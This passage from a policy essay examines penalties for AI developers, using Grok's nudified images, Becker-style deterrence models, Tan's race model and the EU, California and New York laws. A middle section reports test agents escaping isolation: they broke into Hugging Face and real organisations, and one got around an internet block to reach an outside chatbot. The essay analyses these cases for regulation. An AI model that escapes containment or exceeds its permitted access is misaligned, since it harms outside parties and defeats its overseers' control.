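The formal investigations have moved more slowly than Grok itself. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office announced an investigation into how X and xAI handled personal data in connection with Grok (ICO, 2026). The European Commission is investigating the risks of building Grok into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom ran what Digital Policy Alert calls a behavioural audit, using accounts and devices under its own control. In October it dropped several child-protection questions to concentrate on illegal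 content, and it had still not issued a provisional finding when it last updated its case page (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

The EU had also not fined X over Grok by early December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists only three companies fined under the Digital Services Act. X is one of them, but its €120 million fine was for other breaches, and the Commission imposed it on 5 December 2025, before the flood of images began. The EU has since banned nudifier systems, but the ban took effect eleven months after the images appeared.

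### Did the threat of penalties deter X?

Regulators may have forced X to act, but concern for its reputation alone might have led it to make the same changes on the same days. The first restriction came three or four days after Ofcom contacted X, just before or on Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after the formal investigation opened. X also faced pressure from many others in the same fortnight. Victims were complaining in public, newspapers were testing the tool daily, and Engadget reports that 28 women's groups and other organisations had asked Apple and Google to act against the apps.

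The October restrictions are better evidence of the regulator's influence. They covered pornography on the separate Grok service and applied only to people with UK internet addresses. Talks with a British regulator are a more likely reason for a company to protect only British users than general embarrassment is.

It is less clear that the company changed the service because it feared a fine. Ofcom had said in January that gaps in the Online Safety Act left it unable to investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate service, and Ofcom (2026) explained the Act's limits for chatbots again in February. The company may have wanted to look cooperative while the investigation of X was open, or to avoid a new law. But Ofcom is still discussing with the company how the existing Act applies to Grok, so a penalty remained possible.

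All of this concerns getting a company to stop, which is easier than deterring it from starting. Since March 2025, UK law had required X to assess the risk of illegal content, with a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The EU had fined the company weeks earlier. None of this led X to block the undressing of real people before launch, so the penalty its managers expected, if any, was too small to deter them.

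Record use also gave them less reason to switch off a popular feature. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images and the surge may have had other causes.

Such laws may still deter some companies despite a single failure. CCDH's sample doesn't include companies that considered a similar tool and decided against it. Virginia's attorney general accuses xAI of leaving out safeguards that other developers had adopted. If he is right, those developers may have adopted them because of the law, their customers or their own scruples.

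### Tools made for abuse

Nudifier apps exist almost solely to undress people in images, while most of Grok's functions had nothing to do with that. The makers of these apps therefore come much closer than Grok's maker to acting with purpose in the Code's sense. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first nudifier app to around 2019.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies Adult Requests, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan and one of the places where people now trade the results. Some users ask for sexual images of real people and others make them. The study used a classifier to find sexually explicit images, a second detector to find wholly synthetic ones, and a third to find photographs with only parts of the body altered. It then separated celebrities from everyone else. It also covers the supply chain, which matters for governance because the person who fulfils a request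 may have built none of the software.

These people are hard to threaten with punishment when they are anonymous, so the companies they depend on may be better targets. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* maps the technologies these people use. It cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had dealt a "major blow" to the trade by banning content depicting real people. The ban is an example of deterrence by denial, and it didn't require identifying any users. Its effect may not last, because models already downloaded keep working and other sites can host the rest. X, by contrast, could put Grok's editor behind a paywall in a day and add a filter the following week, because the model ran on its own computers.

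Regulators sometimes penalize makers of abusive tools for violations other than the abuse itself. By January 2026, Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site for failing to check its visitors' ages. The fine did not address what the site did to the people in the photographs.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Testing AI before release can also endanger outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

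METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had failed to keep the agents out of a real company's systems and to stop them in time.

In a similar case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, and the incidents dated back to April. The tests lacked a correctly configured barrier between the exercise and the internet, and monitoring good enough to notice the mistake within days instead of months.

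On these facts, the first incidents look more like negligence than recklessness, because the tests were misconfigured by mistake and neither company appears to have known that its agents could reach outsiders. Under Hand's formula, both companies still look negligent. They were deliberately testing how well their models could attack computers, so the possible loss was large and easy to foresee, and a second check of the network settings would have taken little effort.

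Both companies then suspended some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These measures did not end the problem at OpenAI. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The harm was much smaller than in July. But if something similar hurt someone, OpenAI's legal position would be worse, because it now knew its barriers could fail. A court would also ask whether the precautions OpenAI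 had added since the summer were enough to justify continuing.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the model. In internal tests, it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The summer's incidents had exposed a similar weakness, but this time OpenAI found it before any customer had the model.

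OpenAI and X differed mostly in when they acted. OpenAI tested for a specific danger and based its release decision on the result, while X added its main restriction on Grok after two weeks of public abuse. This comparison may favor OpenAI, because outsiders could count Grok's images themselves but largely have to trust OpenAI's account of its internal tests.

It's also unclear what persuaded OpenAI to wait. By then a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and the company had just paused much of its training, so caution, embarrassment and fear of legal trouble could all have been reasons. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, since it issued the system card for GPT-6.2, the next model in the series, about seven weeks after the report that it would not release the predecessor. A company may find it much harder to hold back a model when it has no replacement nearly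 ready.

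## How the threat of a penalty changes a developer's choice

Holding back a product costs some companies much more than others. Economists have a simple model for weighing such costs against the threat of a penalty. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

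For an AI developer, the model says that the company will skip a safeguard if

gain from skipping it > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

The gain can be money saved, as when a firm doesn't buy pollution-control equipment (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*).

Suppose a company saves $20 million by releasing a model without a misuse filter. The regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and proving it, and the fine is $50 million. The expected penalty is $5 million, so on average the company is $15 million better off without the filter. To remove that advantage, the regulator could raise the fine to $200 million or raise the chance of a penalty to 40%. Either change alone brings the expected penalty to $20 million, and a higher expected penalty would make the filter the cheaper choice.

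Even a very large maximum fine, such as the one X faced in the UK, can have little effect if managers think they will probably never pay it.

### How large the penalty should be

A $200 million fine is enough to make the company install the filter, but the filter may not be worth installing. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give a rule that takes this into account:

best fine = harm ÷ chance of detection.

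Suppose that leaving out the filter causes $60 million of expected harm. With a 10% chance of detection, the best fine is $600 million, so that the company expects to pay $60 million and will leave out the filter only if doing so saves more than that. If the expected harm were only $8 million, the best fine would be $80 million. The company would then leave out the filter, expecting to pay $8 million to save $20 million. This is acceptable under the rule because the filter costs more than the harm it prevents. The comparison is the same as in Hand's formula, adjusted for offenders who aren't caught.

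The rule counts the company's savings as a benefit to society. That is reasonable when an honest developer saves on engineering costs, but much less so when a fraud gang makes money from cloned voices. Polinsky and Shavell note that some writers would not count gains from harmful acts. The law would then aim to deter more of these acts, and possibly to stop them altogether.

Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so a regulator can save money by inspecting less often and setting higher fines. A $2 billion fine with a 1% chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $200 million fine with a 10% chance, and it needs far fewer inspectors. But Becker points out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Polinsky and Shavell add that people may find severe punishment unfair, and that a company needs a reason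 to stop at a small violation instead of committing a large one. If the fine for a missing filter is as high as the fine for hiding a dangerous test result, a company that has already left out the filter risks little more by hiding the result.

A regulator's mistakes also weaken a penalty. Suppose the regulator investigates 10% of developers, wrongly clears 20% of the guilty ones it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the careful ones. With a $200 million fine, a developer without a filter expects to pay $16 million and a careful developer expects to pay $2 million. The filter therefore saves only $14 million in expected fines, less than its $20 million cost. The fine would have to rise to about $286 million for the filter to save as much as it costs.

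The fear of a wrongful fine can also push companies the other way, into excessive precautions, if a little extra care makes such a fine less likely. A vague standard such as the EU's test for missing safeguards could have both effects.

### When the company cannot pay

Dividing the harm by the chance of detection often gives a fine larger than everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a person with $30,000 treats a court judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because both take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

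The filter from the discussion of Hand's formula costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, it saves a company that can pay in full $16 million a year in expected damages. A start-up with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the filter saves it only $0.8 million a year, and the start-up leaves the filter out. A company needs more than $625 million in assets before the filter saves it more than the filter costs.

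Shavell found that negligence rules give poorer companies a stronger reason to be careful, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. In the filter example, these rules lower the threshold to $500 million, so the $100 million start-up still has no financial reason to install the filter.

A penalty for the missing safeguard can work where damages for the harm fail. Polinsky and Shavell explain that such a penalty needs to match only the expected harm, which is much smaller than the actual harm in a disaster. Here the expected harm is $16 million a year. The start-up could pay the $16 million fine needed if an inspector is certain to notice the missing filter, and even the $64 million fine needed if the chance of detection is 25%.

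This is a strong argument for inspecting safeguards before anything goes wrong. But inspection requires a regulator who knows which safeguards matter, and Shavell warns that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them. A company that follows the rules also doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still release too many risky products.

The law can also extend liability to a parent company or threaten managers with prison. Or it can require firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

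A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company, and the worst imaginable one would leave no court to collect a penalty. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, therefore proposes that developers hand over a large sum before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without independent safety certification would lose the money whether or not a disaster followed. This removes the need for a court to collect the penalty after a catastrophe, but it relies heavily on certifiers to recognise an unsafe system before anyone has seen it fail.

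### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In the basic formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from recent reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of a 2013 essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even very severe punishment does little to deter offenders who think they are unlikely to be caught.

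Becker reports similar evidence from two earlier studies in the 1960s, which used data from US states on seven serious crimes, from murder to car theft. States had fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. These comparisons don't prove that conviction rates caused the difference, because a lot of crime may overload a state's police and courts, so that they convict a smaller share of offenders.

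Becker explains the pattern by attitudes to risk. A likely, mild penalty deters someone who likes risk more than an unlikely, severe one with the same expected loss. The reverse is true for someone who dislikes risk.

The seven crimes have little in common with releasing an AI model. The Office of Justice Programs, the institute's parent agency, says that severe penalties fail partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. A large AI company has lawyers who can look up the maximum fine, so the severity of a penalty probably matters more to it than to a burglar. On Becker's account, severity should also matter more to a cautious company than to a founder who has risked everything to get to market first.

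Unlike a burglar, who hopes to stay unidentified, an AI company puts its name on its product. Its risk of being caught therefore depends on whether someone discovers and proves that its safeguards were inadequate. The closest equivalent of a police patrol is a regulator that tests released models, as Ofcom did with Grok.

The tests deter only if developers know about them, because people respond to how likely they think a penalty is. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders may be slow to notice an increase in enforcement. The research on crime is a good reason for a regulator with a limited budget to fund detection before asking for higher fines, but it is little help in predicting how much a developer's behaviour would change.

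### How a race raises the gain

Competition makes skipping safeguards more profitable. Suppose leaving out the $20 million filter also gets the model to market a month before a rival's, and the extra month is worth $180 million. The total gain from skipping the filter is then $200 million. With a 10% chance of a penalty, the fine has to be $2 billion, ten times as much as before, to remove the advantage.

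Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The researchers stress that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

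Tan's model makes a more surprising claim, that in some races the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two equally matched players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy leads and the other follows. The model uses five quantities:

- **V** is the value of the prize.
- **S** is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.
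- **I** is the leader's cost of deploying.
- **π** is the probability that the system is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, but each extra month adds less.
- **D** is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players suffer the catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The term (1 − π)D is therefore the same in both lines and cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

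V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π),

and D does not appear in this condition.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion. If the prize is worth $40 billion, the leader's expected payoff is 32 − 40 − 10, a loss of $18 billion. The follower expects to lose $40 billion. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, although deploying loses money on average. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", here from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If it cost each player $400 billion, the lower limit would stay the same and the upper limit would rise to $112.5 billion.

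The incentive to go first is stronger if each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. It believes that going first cuts the expected cost of a catastrophe by $20 billion. That exceeds the $10 billion cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

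The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the player would be comparing a loss of $18 billion with no loss. Tan cites a RAND study of the choice before a race begins, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first.

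The winner-takes-all assumption also poorly describes today's market, in which several companies sell competing models. In the example, if the follower were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, neither player would deploy before it was worthwhile for the two of them together. Tan suggests moving toward this with a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of success.

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it must be twice D to make the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players. That is $400 billion in the example, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still make early deployment less attractive to the leader.

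The required sum may be too high, because in Tan's equations a developer pays the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, however, a developer loses its deposit for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss can deter as much as a larger loss with a 20% chance, so $80 billion would have the same effect. That is still an enormous deposit, but it again shows that a penalty for the act can be much smaller than one for the disaster.

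Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone survives, would not slow the race by itself. In Tan's model, though, a developer can still be deterred by harm that its rivals don't share. This could reconcile the prediction with OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in, which caused embarrassment and legal risk for OpenAI in particular.

### Escalating penalties and honest reports

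Regulators rarely begin with the largest fine available. In graduated enforcement, an approach Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992, they start with advice and warnings. If a company doesn't cooperate, they might impose a small fine, then a large one, and finally take away its permission to operate. Regulators can then keep the measures that are expensive to carry out for companies that ignore the earlier ones. At every stage, a company also has something more to lose if it still doesn't cooperate.

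Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of repeat offenders supports part of this approach. When ordinary penalties are too weak, a higher penalty for a second offence gives a company an extra reason to avoid the first. A record of violations also helps the regulator identify the companies most likely to offend again.

Escalation works badly when the first offence can do most of the damage. For an open-weight model, a warning after release comes too late. Gaps remained after each official step even with Grok, which X could change at any time. For the most dangerous models, regulators would have to start with something stronger than a warning, such as requiring them to pass an inspection before release.

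Regulators also depend on companies to report their own failures, and a harsh penalty can discourage them from doing so. Suppose the fine for a missing safeguard is $250 million and the chance of detection is 10%. A company that keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $25 million. If confessing means paying the full $250 million, the company expects to pay ten times as much by reporting the failure. A company may also avoid running tests that could reveal problems, or avoid keeping written records.

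Polinsky and Shavell's solution is to set the fine for those who report themselves just below the expected fine for those who don't. If the fine for self-reporting is $24 million, confessing is slightly cheaper than hiding. Skipping the safeguard still loses money, since it saves only $20 million. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and may learn of the problem early enough to limit the harm, as with an oil spill.

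The public may find it scandalous that a company that admits a violation is fined $24 million instead of $250 million. The discount is justified only because the company had a 90% chance of not being caught. Once a victim has gone public, that chance is mostly gone and an admission gives the regulator much less, so the company should no longer get the discount.

A company may report a failure that is not an offence but that other developers could learn from, as Anthropic did when it described its misconfigured tests. If regulators treated every such report as a confession, developers would have good reason to disclose less. Regulators could instead reserve their harshest penalties for concealing failures and repeating known mistakes.

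### Careless, reckless and malicious actors

A careless company doesn't weigh a penalty against a risk it has never noticed. A higher fine may lead some companies to look for risks, but a duty to test is more direct, because the company knows whether it has run the tests. Guidance and warnings also help, because they cost little to issue and make it harder for a company to plead ignorance later.

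The basic formula best describes a reckless company, which knows the risk and thinks it worth taking. To deter it, regulators can raise the chance of detection or the size of the penalty. They can also reduce the gain from taking the risk by holding all competitors to the same rule, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind.

A fine on the company may not be enough to deter the manager who makes the decision. The company can dock his pay or dismiss him, but it can't take more money than he has. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see a case for imprisoning employees who can cause more harm than they can pay for, even where their employer could pay the whole fine. This should be a last resort, since prison is costly and an honest manager might block useful products for fear of being wrongly convicted.

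Malicious actors are the hardest to deter. Polinsky and Shavell observe that people who intend harm are more likely to conceal their acts, and that the benefits they expect may make them harder to discourage. Many also have too little money for a fine to matter. The National Institute of Justice considers prison good for keeping offenders from causing more harm while they are inside, but unlikely to deter future crime. For a company, the equivalent of prison is losing the right to operate in a market. The length of such a ban should depend on the harm it would prevent, not on how likely the offender was to be caught.

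People who make nudifier apps usually want money, so cutting off their payments or customers can make the business not worth running. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's network out of hatred has no profits to lose, and if he also expects to stay anonymous, the only thing likely to stop him is being unable to get the tools.

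## Laws that require safeguards: duties, inspection and fines

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. These laws require developers to take steps such as testing a model or publishing a safety policy, so regulators can penalise a missing safeguard before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act is the most demanding and carries the largest fines. But by early December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against model developers, had taken no publicly known enforcement step beyond asking them questions.

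### The EU's duties on model developers

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

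Those duties have little to do with safety. The Act's safety duties cover only models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate such a model. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the developer must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

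Article 55 therefore makes testing a legal duty in its own right, so a company can't escape blame by never running any tests.

A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico. The code is more specific than the Act. For example, it gives developers five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it sets out when they should bring in outside evaluators. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, saying that the Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models. Article 55 doesn't mention outsiders, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could try to argue that its own testing was enough.

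### What the Commission can do

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

1. It can request documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model itself and demand access to do so (Article 92).
3. It can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
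4. It can impose a fine (Article 101).

A developer that ignores a request from the European Commission under Article 93 of the EU AI Act risks a fine. This is close to the graduated enforcement that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it does not need to prove recklessness. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also consider commitments the developer made under a code of practice, which gives developers a modest reason to sign one.

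Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the fines for AI systems, not AI models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a maximum fine of 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for practices the Act bans. These now include nudifier systems, under the missing-safeguards test in Article 5(1a). The maximum is 3% or €15 million for many other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority.

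National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems. The EU's AI Office enforces them when one company makes both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok's image tools on X meet at least the second condition, so the AI Office would probably handle a case against them under the nudifier ban. For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

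The Commission can learn of a breach from the company's own incident reports, for which it has published a template (described in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Those businesses may be useful informants because they see every day how the model behaves and have a commercial reason to complain if its developer hides a fault.

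The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise it and alert it to risks, but they do this alongside other jobs.

OpenAI will soon have further duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU law the Commission is using to investigate X. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services on 31 August and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the extra rules. The Commission classed the chatbot as a search engine to bring it under the law. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, which a developer could otherwise give less priority than weapons or cyberattacks.

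### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

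The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that makes AI systems may ignore a "simple" request but may not give a misleading answer. For developers of general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring even a "simple" one could be risky. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that every company had replied.

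By then the European Commission was also concerned about AI agents that had broken out of their tests. On 9 October, it called a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss the loss of control over models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

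On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

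Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

For deterrence, the most important point is that a duty to report can't reveal incidents the company never noticed. A company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring, so the Commission shouldn't treat a short list of incidents as a sign of safety without also checking how the company looks for them. Its questions about monitoring are a reasonable start, but checking the answers would require evaluations or access to the company's records.

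Virkkunen said that information requests are the usual first step and that investigations could follow. Reports differ on whether the Commission is already "investigating", partly because journalists use the word for any official inquiry. No report by early December described a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to their tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority.

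The Commission takes a different view. One of its officials told the press, as quoted by Punto Informatico, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

The text supports both sides. The exemption mentions testing by name, and its purpose is to leave laboratories free to experiment. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the word "development" would mean little if the duty never applied before sale. The exemption also leaves out testing "in real world conditions". That exception does not seem to cover an agent attacking a real company, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended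 purpose, and nobody intended these agents to reach the outside world.

The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so a company would have a weaker defence if it was testing a model that customers could already use. The Commission has asked which models caused the incidents, and the answer may determine how much of the dispute a court has to settle.

The official's answer works better for responding to harm than for preventing it. Suppose two laboratories run the same hacking test behind the same faulty barrier, but only one has an agent that happens to find the fault and break into a European company. On the Commission's reading, only that laboratory is subject to the Act, although both were equally careless. A penalty for the faulty barrier itself would be easier to predict and would give both laboratories a reason to check it, but lawmakers would probably have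 to narrow the exemption.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Examples include a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It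 must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that it uses internally.

The company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

However, the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if its agents' conduct met the criteria for deception, which could be disputed.

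SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An accountant who learned that the company had cancelled its safety tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

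Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. In February 2026 Fortune reported the first prominent allegation of a breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with "high" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty is publicly known to have followed.

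This dispute shows how much depends on a document that the company writes itself. OpenAI had to defend its conduct against a public promise, which the law would not have required a year earlier. But it also had some say in what the promise meant, and a company that wants to avoid such disputes can write a vaguer promise.

### New York, and the question of outside audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of how the state enforces its main duties. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it resembles SB 53 and applies to developers of a similar size. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Act leaves whistleblower protection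 to the state's labour law.

Neither state's law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this gap. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for the public to report misconduct.

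The two ideas depend on each other. Developers pay the private certifiers that examine them and can switch to more lenient ones, which tempts certifiers to be lenient. Rules on conflicts of interest reduce that temptation. But a register alone doesn't make anyone commission an audit, and a voluntary certificate will mostly attract developers that expect to pass.

A company can pass an audit of whether it followed its own framework by running every test it promised, even if the tests were too easy. To judge whether the model is safe enough to release, an auditor needs access to the model and a standard that the company did not write.

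### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models or apply safeguards, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September.

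The FTC could act if a company misled customers about its safeguards, or if poor safeguards caused substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. But it generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the broad ban on such practices. Instead, it usually obtains an order telling the company how to behave, and can seek a fine if the company disobeys. So a developer that has never been in trouble with the FTC has less to fear than one already under an order.

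The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than the state laws. Developers would have to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before deployment, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without doing so. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress meets in January 2027. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, notes that the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. That may help a new bill, though a president can still veto it.

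President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also directed officials to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

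### Why the UK's law reached X but not Grok's maker

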